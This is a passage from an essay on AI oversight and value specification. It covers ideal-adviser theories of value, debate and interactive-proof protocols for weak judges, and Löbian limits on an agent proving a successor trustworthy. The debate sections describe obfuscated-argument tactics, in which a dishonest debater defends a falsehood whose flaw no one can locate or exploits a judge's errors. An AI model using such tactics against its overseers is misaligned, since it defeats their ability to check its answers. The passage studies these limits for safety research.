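Philosophers have long questioned whether ideal advisers could exist even in principle. David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), considers what an adviser would need to compare all the lives a person might lead. Reading descriptions would not be enough if part of the lives' value lies in what they are like to live. But living them one after another would change what they are like, because the adviser would remember the earlier ones. Someone who remembers ten careers in the city, for instance, cannot experience an Amish life as a person who knows no alternatives would.

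Sobel also considers giving the adviser amnesia before each life and restoring every memory at the end. He doubts this would help, because someone who suddenly remembered all those lives might not weigh them well. Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), adds that people experience their lives through their own traits and concerns. The temperament needed to appreciate a quiet, devout life may prevent someone from appreciating a reckless one. If an adviser acquired every temperament, it would be unclear why the original person should care what someone so different wanted for her.

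One reply is to require less of the adviser. A person choosing between two jobs needs an adviser who understands those two jobs, not every possible life. This answers the objection for many everyday choices, but not for a choice between two lives that no one person could appreciate. It also means giving up on a single standard for everything.

Another reply is to use several advisers, each of whom knows one life well. Mahran's panels show that a group can draw distinctions that none of its members can draw alone. But combining perceptions is easier than combining preferences. Adler's *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016) points out that theories appealing to a community of ideal advisers must aggregate the advisers' rankings. It also asks whether there is reason to think that idealised advisers could still disagree.

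If advisers can disagree, voting may not settle the matter. Suppose one adviser ranks three lives A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each life loses to another by a majority. A different rule for combining the rankings could produce a winner, but different rules can produce different winners.

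### Which idealisation counts?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has been inclined to accept an ideal-adviser view, argues that this problem also arises for a single person. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Would reading it make her better informed, or would it brainwash her? She can predict that afterwards she would say it had made her better informed, but she can't conclude from this whether to trust the person she would become.

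The agent needs a way to choose between idealisations, and Carlsmith finds problems with every obvious method. Anyone who specifies the procedure without consulting her attitudes must decide whether she should be calm, empathetic or imaginative, and these choices already reflect values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a similar objection to Christiano's brain model. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, so perhaps the model should leave it out. But knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people care about others who are hungry. The length of the deliberation might also affect its conclusion, and few people have reliable intuitions about how long it should be.

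She could instead use the procedure that she currently favours. But she may favour several, or be mistaken about one of them. If it told her to abandon something she loves, she might reasonably doubt the procedure. Appealing to the procedure she would choose after being idealised is circular, much like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Requiring the idealised person to approve of the procedure that produced her barely helps, because successful brainwashing might produce the same approval. (Whether values that endorse themselves are good values is a broader dispute.)

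Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that all reasonable idealisations agree in the end, and suggests that a procedure could survey different starting points to see whether one result stands out as best. He also admits that different satisfactory definitions might settle on different, equally self-consistent results, in which case choosing the best one would require a further standard.

Carlsmith thinks that partial agreement among idealised selves may often be good enough. People can disagree about exactly who counts as bald without doubting that some people are. Similarly, if nearly every plausible idealisation of the altruist rejects spending her life eating bricks, she has good reason not to, even if those idealisations disagree about the egoist novel. He concludes that she should treat her possible idealised selves as advisers whom she can choose to trust to different degrees, not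 as authorities that determine what she must value.

This seems the best way to keep what is useful in the view, though it makes the view less ambitious. A precise definition can give the altruist a definite target, but the target may still be the wrong one. The same is true of standards she can apply today, since being able to count someone's good deeds does not prove that counting them is the right way to judge character. But a named standard carries an additional risk because she has to commit to it before seeing most of what it recommends.

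### When small differences change the result

Finally, even one carefully chosen procedure might give very different results after tiny changes. Suppose the altruist would accept egoism if she read the novel first, and would then find a reply to it unconvincing. If she read the reply first, the novel would never persuade her. She has read the same two books either way, so full information does not determine what she values.

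A long deliberation would give such accidents many chances to accumulate. Participants in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* raised this concern about Christiano's proposal. Early decisions about the imaginary environment would affect later ones, and designing a world might change the designer's character. With unlimited computing power, she might invent an attractive companion or stimulate her own pleasure and never return to the question.

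Christiano's definition of *U* would still be precise even if the deliberation were chaotic, since it specifies one starting point and one environment. But if starting the deliberation a minute later would have reversed the answer, it is hard to see why the altruist should give it much weight.

Yudkowsky's measure of spread is meant to deal with this. Where small changes lead to different volitions, the procedure should leave options open and wait for people to decide. A more exact version could count one outcome as better than another only if every idealisation in a chosen range ranks it higher. This might rule out torture but leave a choice between music and poetry undecided. Widening the range makes the verdicts more robust but also fewer, and someone still has to choose the range.

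This approach seems reasonable if the differences between paths are accidental, but it cannot remove an error that all the paths share. In Christiano's own example, a person who finds herself with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that she is in a hypothetical situation, and might come to care more about hypothetical people. Every version of her would make the same discovery, so their agreement would not show that the change was an improvement. HCH might reduce this problem by letting each copy work on a small question for an ordinary afternoon, but a copy who knew how the system worked could still realise that she was a copy.

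## The view that a weak judge can enforce a stronger standard by checking

Someone who can name a standard but not apply it may still be able to recognise an answer that meets it. To find the factors of 8,051, most people would try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would reach the smaller factor, 83, on the twenty-third prime. If someone tells them that the factors are 83 and 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication and don't have to trust that person.

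The gap in difficulty between finding a number's factors and checking them grows with the size of the number. Nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers posted as a challenge, but a laptop could check a proposed pair almost instantly.

A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time procedure can answer. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a witness, a short piece of evidence that such a procedure can check. For example, "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 100?" belongs to NP, and 83 is a witness. Nearly all specialists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

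A witness doesn't help with every question. Showing that White can force a win in chess requires a reply to everything Black might do, so a single sequence of White's moves is not enough. For questions like this, a weak judge needs some other way to check.

### Checking at random

One option is to test an answer at random. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* is 1,000. Suppose someone supplies a matrix *C* and claims that it is the product of *A* and *B*. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check the claim without working out the product:

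- Toss a coin *n* times to choose a vector *r*, a column of *n* entries that are each 0 or 1.
- Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
- Multiply *C* by *r*, and reject the claim if the two columns differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes *n*² multiplications, so a trial takes 3*n*², or three million when *n* is 1,000.

Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed product *C* has 51 as its last entry. If *r* is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the judge misses the error. If *r* is (0, 1), the judge gets (22, 50) from *A* and *B* but (22, 51) from *C*, and rejects the claim. The judge catches the error with two of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1).

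A wrong product passes a trial with probability at most 1/2. If *C* is wrong, the table of differences between *C* and the true product has a nonzero entry somewhere, say in column *j*. When every coin toss is fixed except the one for entry *j* of the vector, changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the result for the row containing the error, so that row can pass with at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. A correct product always passes.

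The test is complete, in the sense used earlier, and very nearly sound. The guarantee also covers wrong answers that an opponent designed to fool the judge, as long as the opponent commits to *C* before the judge tosses the coins. If the judge reused one vector, an opponent could easily learn which errors the test would miss.

### Questioning a prover nobody trusts

Randomness is even more useful when the judge can ask questions. Suppose a guest claims that two wines differ, but the host tastes no difference. The host secretly tosses a coin to decide which bottle to pour from, hands over the glass, and asks which wine it is. If the wines taste the same, the guest can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

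The host has confirmed a difference that he cannot taste. This is consistent with Mahran's result that a judge's verdicts cannot differ where it perceives no difference, because the host knows which bottle he used and checks the guest's answers against that. He learns that the guest can tell the wines apart, but he does not learn which is better.

This is a small interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak judge of a claim. An honest prover can convince the judge of a true claim, but the judge rejects a false one with high probability whatever the prover does.

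Interactive proofs can also establish totals that the judge could never add up. Suppose a formula *g* has 100 variables and is built by addition and multiplication. The claim is that its values over all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1 add up to *K*. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so only remainders after division by that prime matter.

1. The prover sends a formula *s* in one variable. It is supposed to be the total with the first variable left open and the other 99 still running over 0 and 1.
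2. The judge checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = *K*. If *K* is wrong and the check succeeds, then *s* must be wrong too.
3. The judge picks a random number *r* and asks the prover to show that *s*(*r*) is the correct total when the first variable equals *r*.
4. They do the same for each remaining variable. At the end every variable has a value, and the judge calculates *g* once without help.

Two different one-variable formulas of degree *d* (the highest power of the variable) agree at no more than *d* values. If the prover's formula is wrong, it is therefore very likely to differ from the true one at a random *r*, and the prover must then defend another false claim. If each variable appears to at most the third power and the prime is about a trillion, a false total passes all 100 rounds with probability below one in a billion.

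Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE, in a paper published in 1992. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time judge can settle through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. For many board games, PSPACE includes the question of whether the first player can force a win, on boards of any size, when the rules limit the number of moves. So in principle, a judge who plays badly could verify a perfect player's verdict, even with no reason to trust that player.

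The method relies on the judge having the formula itself, because in the last step the judge assigns values such as 417 to variables that normally take only the values 0 and 1. A lawyer can judge a contract with or without a certain clause, but not one in which the clause is present to degree 417. If human judgement is part of the criterion, the judge can only ask for opinions about real cases. Human judgement is then a black box, which gives answers without revealing how it works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may consult a black box.

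### Adding an opponent

Debate avoids this problem by giving the prover an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information.

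In one of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska too soon. But the judge doesn't need to hear everything about Alaska and Bali, because each debater has a reason to raise the most important point.

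Debate can also settle a count that the judge could not carry out. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge asks her how many are below 512 and how many are not. The correct counts are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice divides that half again, and after ten divisions she is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number. A hundred divisions would be enough for the primes below 2¹⁰⁰.

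Irving and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that for every question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfectly played debate gives the right answer. This holds because any such question can take the form "Alice has a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another statement, and so on, until the judge accepts". The chess beginner's criterion, "White can force a win from here", has the same form. Unlike an interactive proof, debate keeps this power when the computation queries a black box.

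The judge may not have to read much of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a network of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that operation and the two inputs to it. For a network of about a million operations, this comes to 23 bits. More generally, they show that for any problem efficient debates can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

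However, these theorems assume that the debaters play perfectly, which generally requires unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies the agreed rule without error. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies. They also say that debate with people depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

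### A flaw that neither debater can find

The second assumption about debaters, that they can always find a lie, failed in experiments with people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in debates about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew must be flawed, although neither could say where.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048. An honest debater can show that the number is composite, because some tests detect composite numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. If she guesses, the dishonest debater divides the range she chose again, and the false claim is probably in a range she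 didn't choose.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for defending a false statement *F*. The debater chooses a statement *A* that neither debater can assess, such as that some immensely distant digit of pi is even, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second claim is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, since logicians count "if *A*, then *F*" as true whenever *A* is false. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way, using a new statement. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of them false, so a judge who examines 100 at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it.

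An honest argument can look much the same, since it may also have a thousand necessary steps, and the dishonest debater can insist that one is wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA case itself would defeat debate, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof that a test works. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. An expert who has solved many similar problems might find an approach suspicious but be unable to justify that suspicion to a layperson.

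They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have written out in full for a judge to check. In their analogy, this reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins. The judge still saves time because she need not read everything, but a short debate can no longer replace an argument too large for anyone to write, as was originally hoped.

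### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras respond by working within this limit. In their "doubly-efficient" debate, Alice writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it. An obfuscated argument no longer works because its flaw must appear in one of the written steps. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, for instance, Alice would have to write out impossibly many divisions or give a false reason for skipping them.

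Brown-Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 concerns any computation that takes *T* steps, some of which may consult human judgement. An honest debater needs only a little more than *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge asks for a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that people could use debate to supervise an AI system that drafts a long contract, and would need to read only a few sentences of the contract.

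Bob can find the bad step only if he can predict what a person would say about each step, so the theorem assumes that both debaters have access to the judge's answers. A second theorem allows people's answers to vary at random. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with it.

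This version requires that small changes in people's answers have a limited effect on the conclusion. If shifting the probability of each answer by 1% can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most *K*%, the number of human judgements grows with *K*². The honest side is guaranteed only a three-in-five chance of winning a debate, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable.

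The drawback is that someone must be able to write out the whole argument. The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that a version people can follow may be far too long to produce, even when an AI system can reach the answer in a few steps. The debate could then cover only part of the argument, and flaws could again stay hidden.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task so that he doesn't need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that claim. She gains in proportion to his error, but only if she is right about the direction.

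Suppose one of Alice's ten smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, his estimate is off by only one point, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate.

However, Bob can also attack a good argument by casting a little doubt on every claim in it. Honest arguments therefore have to be stable. A breakdown into smaller claims is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each answer has at most an *ε* chance of being changed, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of changing. If two-thirds of studies say that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority of studies say so, then *ρ* is 4. If the conclusion needs all 1,000 steps of an argument to hold, *ρ* is 1,000.

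The main theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on Alice's average payoff. If, for nearly all questions, Alice has a stable breakdown and knows the right answer to every part, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on nearly all of them against any Bob, where *d* is the number of levels. The upper bound holds even without stability: whatever Alice does, some Bob can keep her average payoff to at most 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim has few parts.

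The second half concerns averages over many questions, so Alice might still get away with a lie on a particular one. It also lets Bob choose his strategy after Alice has fixed hers. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability by changes in conditional probabilities (how likely one answer is given the others) instead of changes in each answer's overall probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a correction in July 2026.

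*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The three researchers who found and fixed the error also worked on this protocol. Alice says which of her smaller claims are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion depends too delicately on them, in which case she loses, or choose one at random to examine further.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, and that the claim is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. One-sixth is a quarter of two-thirds, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking a random paper from those she counts as support. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single mistake could reverse the result, so Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive.

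With five levels and *ρ* = 4 at each, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 runs would catch it with 99% probability. If every claim had 99 parts, reading the whole tree would mean checking more than nine billion claims. The guarantee holds for each question, and neither debater has to know the other's strategy. Bob needs to know only how Alice's conclusion depends on her claims, not which of them are false.

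Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. When the smallest questions are all different and human judgement is a black box, any protocol needs a number of judgements at least proportional to *ρ* raised to the power *d*. If someone halves an ordinary proof with 1,024 necessary steps ten times, *ρ* is 2 at every level and the bound is proportional to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the judge might as well read the whole proof. Barnes and Christiano suspected something similar in 2020, when they wrote that a judge could trust only arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. The newer theorems seem mainly to make that limit precise, not to remove it.

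Stability may make the second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able parties, one of whom tells the truth. They instead use a single untrusted prover and assume that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers changed. If changing 1% of the answers can't alter the result, a false result must rest on errors in more than 1% of them, and 300 random checks would find at least one error about 95% of the time. Checking that the prover asked the right questions is harder, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. The paper uses further interactive proofs for this. It also cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation that consults a black box.

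### The last step

A debate ends when the judge answers a small question, and the theorems on debate with human judgement treat that answer as correct. They therefore guarantee that the judge reaches the verdict she would have reached by answering all the small questions herself and combining the answers by the agreed rules, even though doing so may be far beyond her ability alone. But if she consistently mistakes a confident tone for good evidence, the debaters can lead her to the conclusion that her mistake supports.

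Even occasional mistakes by the judge can hide a liar who rarely loses. In the example with 4,700 runs, an honest Alice never loses if the judge is perfect, so a single loss shows that she is lying. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice loses about 47 runs. A liar might lose only four or five more, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Asking several people about each final question would help if their errors were independent, but not if they shared a misconception. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when the judge gives wrong answers to some fixed set of questions. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately people and AI models judge in practice.

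The criterion must also break down into steps of this kind. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained from seeing many examples, and they expect debate to work mainly for the first. When a grandmaster calls a position "harmonious", he may be right but have no argument that would lead a beginner to a step she can judge. Seeing the position played out would show her only whether it was good for winning. That is a different criterion from harmony, though it may be the one she cares about.

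## The view that a stronger successor must be proved trustworthy

Debate lets a weak judge examine answers one at a time. An agent that hands control to a successor gives up that chance, because the successor then makes every choice, including who comes next. Some researchers conclude that an agent should hand over control only when it has a proof that the successor is trustworthy. This concern led Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares to write a report, announced by MIRI in 2015, on how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is.

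Good evidence may not be enough if handovers keep happening. If each handover has a 1% chance of installing a bad successor, the chance of getting through 100 safely is about 37%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), a preprint, considers a gate that accepts or rejects each update in an endless series. The gate must keep accepting good updates forever, while its chances of accepting an unsafe one must add up to a finite total. The preprint argues that a gate that only classifies updates as safe or unsafe cannot do both if its rate of false acceptances falls like 1/*n*² or any other power steeper than 1/*n*. A stricter classifier also rejects more good updates. A gate that instead verifies each update can keep accepting good ones at a steady rate.

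### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that requires a proof before every change to itself. It starts with a method for acting in the world, possibly a poor one, and a routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the computer it runs on, its own initial code, the environments it might be in, and a utility function, such as the expected sum of its future rewards. The routine searches for a program that would rewrite the machine's code, and for a proof that running this program now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may change anything, including the search routine.

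If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. It therefore accepts a small improvement only if it can prove that making the change now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal", though the test compares it only with what the machine would otherwise have found. The proof need not involve exact utilities. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, the machine might only have to show that making the change would take a negligible part of its lifetime.

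Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they include the claim that a robot's battery lasts a day when it lasts an hour, a valid proof may lead to a disastrous rewrite.

### Improvements that no proof reaches

The Gödel machine is a proof-checking certifier, and Moser and colleagues showed that such certifiers are sound but miss infinitely many real improvements. Suppose program *p* searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one, while program *q* outputs 1 immediately. Under their simple score, *q* improves on *p* if and only if the conjecture is true. A machine that cannot prove the conjecture has to reject *q*, even if *q* is better.

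The general argument shows that a sound certifier, one that accepts only real improvements, must miss infinitely many of them. A program could list every pair of programs that the certifier would ever accept by checking every possible proof, but no program can list all the real improvements and nothing else. Such a list would include every program *p* that never outputs 1, paired with a program that does. Anyone could then decide whether a given program ever outputs 1 by running it while watching for its pair on the list, and no procedure can decide this for every program. The certifier's list must therefore omit some real improvements. If it omitted only finitely many, a programmer could add them by hand and get the complete list.

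Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, whether its axioms are too weak or its time too short. He replies that people can't do much with such improvements either. That seems too quick, since doctors adopt treatments on the strength of trials, without any proof that the treatments work. A Gödel machine can use trial results too, because its axioms can include probability theory, but it still has to prove that the results make a rewrite worthwhile. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later system, replaces the proof with tests.)

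### The Löbian obstacle

A more surprising difficulty arises when the successor also acts on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013), and Fallenstein and Soares took it up in their report. ("Tiling" agents build successors like themselves, as a tile repeats a pattern.)

Suppose a program looks after a museum. It takes an action only after proving, in a formal system *S*, that the action is safe for the exhibits. It could install a successor that follows exactly the same rule on a faster computer. To approve the successor, the caretaker has to prove that this is safe:

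1. The caretaker cannot examine the successor's actions one by one, because it cannot predict them. It has to prove something about every action the successor might take. Yudkowsky expresses this as a rule that an agent should talk about its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are phrases like "for every action".
2. From the successor's code, the caretaker proves that the successor takes an action only if *S* proves that the action is safe.
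3. To conclude that the successor's actions are safe, the caretaker also needs to prove in *S* that if *S* proves an action safe, then it is safe.

The caretaker has relied on *S* for everything it has ever done, but the last step requires it to prove, within *S*, that *S*'s proofs are reliable. In 1955, Martin Löb showed that a system containing basic arithmetic can prove "if *S* proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it already proves.

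If the caretaker could complete the third step for every action, it could do so for flooding the gallery, and by Löb's theorem *S* would prove that flooding the gallery is safe. A system that proves such things cannot be relied on to protect the museum. So if *S* is reliable, the caretaker cannot complete the argument and must reject even a successor exactly as cautious as itself, which means it is not reflectively consistent.

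Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If a formal system could prove even the statement "if this system proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not it is true.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose *S* proves "if *S* proves *F*, then *F*", where *F* is any statement, such as "flooding is safe". Let *L* be the sentence "if *S* proves *L*, then *F*". Logicians can construct such a sentence much as programmers can write a program that uses its own code.

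- Imagine that *S* proves *L*. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *S* can also prove that it proves *L*. Combining this with *L* itself, *S* proves *F*.
- By the original supposition, *F* is then true. So if *S* proves *L*, then *F*.
- *S* can carry out all of this reasoning itself, and what it has just proved is *L*.
- Since *S* now really does prove *L*, it can prove that it does, and it therefore proves *F*.

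If *F* is "0 = 1", then "if *S* proves *F*, then *F*" means that *S* is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency would therefore also prove that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he published in 1931.

People who reason about their own knowledge may face a similar problem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, examines the standard logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. In the most popular logic of knowledge, an agent knows that whatever it knows is true, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it does. If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", Löb's argument shows that the agent knows every statement, including the false ones. The usual logic of belief requires beliefs to be consistent, but the same argument shows that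 its agents believe a contradiction.

A defender could reply that these logics cannot express sentences about themselves. Ahrenbach answers that people can, so a logic without them is a poor model of people. He offers two logics with relaxed axioms that avoid the problem. He also considers letting an agent know that its knowledge is true only in the particular cases where it knows something, not in general, but says that abandoning the link between knowledge and truth would need a robust defence that he doesn't attempt. (Agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs can avoid the obstacle, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note.)

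### Trusting only something weaker

The caretaker can approve a successor that relies on a weaker system. Let *S*₀ be ordinary arithmetic and some facts about museums. Let *S*₁ be *S*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever *S*₀ proves is true, let *S*₂ add the same kind of axioms about *S*₁, and so on. A caretaker that uses *S*₃ can complete the third step of the argument for a successor that uses *S*₂, because the missing claim is one of its axioms. That successor can approve one that uses *S*₁, which can approve one that uses *S*₀.

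The process stops after three handovers because the caretaker that uses *S*₀ cannot approve a successor that relies on *S*₀. Starting from *S*₁₀₀₀ would only postpone this. A caretaker that started with all of these systems combined could choose any one of them for its successor, but the system's number would then fall with each handover as before.

Even with faster computers, the successors may also be worse at the job in one respect. If an action is safe but only *S*₃ can prove it safe, later caretakers would never take it. Choosing such successors is an odd policy for an agent that wants to improve, and it gives up the ability that the agent uses to evaluate successors.

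Changing what the agent has to prove can avoid the decline, at least in a simple game. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an agent accepts a successor if there is a proof in arithmetic that the successor cannot lose sooner than the agent itself could. The agent can accept an exact copy, because a copy cannot lose sooner than the original. If everything provable in arithmetic is true, the agent also never loses. It cannot lose in one step, so neither can any successor it accepts. Since the handover takes a step, the agent cannot lose in two steps either, and the same argument extends to any number of steps. The agent never has to prove that everything provable in arithmetic is true, because its designer assumes this.

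The Gödel machine also makes a comparison, between adopting a rewrite and carrying on without it. It may therefore be able to accept some changes without first proving that its whole system is reliable. But if the rewrite is a faster search for proofs, finding later rewrites sooner is an advantage only if they are good, and the machine seems to need some assurance that rewrites it would prove useful really are useful. Schmidhuber points out that a proof that the rewrite is better automatically covers all later changes it leads to, but Löb's theorem may make such a proof hard to find.

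### What limits on proof length change

Real programs cannot search through arbitrarily long proofs. If the successor considers only proofs of up to a million characters, the caretaker can in principle establish what it needs for any single action by checking every text up to that length. If one of them proves the action safe, the caretaker can use that proof. If none does, the caretaker has shown that the successor will never find one. But this means running the successor's whole search in advance, which would take far too long.

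Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, because Critch shows that a version of the theorem still applies to a general argument for all lengths at once. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and let *f* be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose a system proves that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

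The same theorem can also help agents rely on each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Critch considers a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent will cooperate.

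When two FairBots meet, they cooperate if *k* is large enough. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. This implication is the premise that Löb's theorem needs, so the statement does have a proof. The result is surprising because each program seems to be waiting for the other, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that all the mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question, dozens of them, got it wrong at first.

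A proof that the FairBots cooperate causes them to cooperate, whereas in the museum a proof that flooding is safe does nothing to protect the paintings. Agents can therefore use Löb's theorem to coordinate their choices, but not to certify one another's judgment about facts that don't depend on those choices.

### Leaving the checker alone

An engineer may not need a successor that can replace everything. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes letting programs modify themselves freely as long as each modification comes with a proof that a small, trusted checker can verify. The source of the modification doesn't matter, so a language model could write both the modification and the proof without anyone having to trust the model.

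Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. In its notation, "(+ 1 2)" means "add 1 and 2", while "(2 3 4)" would normally be an error because 2 is not an operation. A proposed modification makes a number at the front mean "multiply by this number", so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24. The modification comes with a proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning that everything that worked before still gives the same result, so "(+ 1 2)" is still 3. The proof checker Lean confirms this. Another proposal would double every numerical result. It has no such proof, so the checker rejects it before it takes effect.

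Amin's interpreter can also change the rules for admitting modifications. It has several levels, and a change to the rules at one level has to pass the gate at the level above. The design avoids Löb's theorem because the proof checker stays fixed, so a proof that old programs still work does not have to establish that everything Lean accepts is true. The difficulty would return if someone proposed replacing the checker with one that accepts more proofs. Amin lists the theory of such repeated extensions as an open question.

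The guarantee is also modest, because a conservative extension preserves what the old program did but may behave badly where the old program gave an error. To rule that out, someone has to state and prove a further property. Such proofs can still be very useful when the important properties are easy to state, for example, that a database never loses a record. They are less useful when the successor is built to make judgments its builder could not.

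### A parent that outranks its successor

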